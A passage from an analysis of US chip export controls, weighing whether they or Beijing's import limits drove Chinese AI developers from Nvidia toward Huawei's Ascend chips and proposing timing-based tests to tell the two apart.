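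Supporters of the controls would answer that Beijing had wanted to move to Chinese chips since 2014 and would have closed the market to Nvidia once Huawei was ready. They could add that Huawei would have had better chips without the controls, because it could have used TSMC's best factories and bought Korean memory freely. They would also point to the years of shortage in the meantime. In early December 2026, for example, MiniMax's founder gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

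Huawei's output and market share would fit both accounts. A better test would be which chips Chinese developers choose for training if both governments let them buy Nvidia's best. If they stayed with Huawei's Ascend chips, the years of forced use would have produced a real competitor, as the critics warned. A return to Nvidia would mean that Huawei's sales had depended on a closed market.

Even then, both Beijing's import limits and the American controls would have contributed to the switch. Its timing could help show how much each mattered. Lin reports that analysts expect Huawei's systems to replace some of the lost foreign rentals by 2027. If companies that lose those rentals move their flagship training to Ascend well before companies that keep access to Nvidia, the American rules will have caused much of the change. The controls will have mattered less if both groups move together after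 an order from Beijing.
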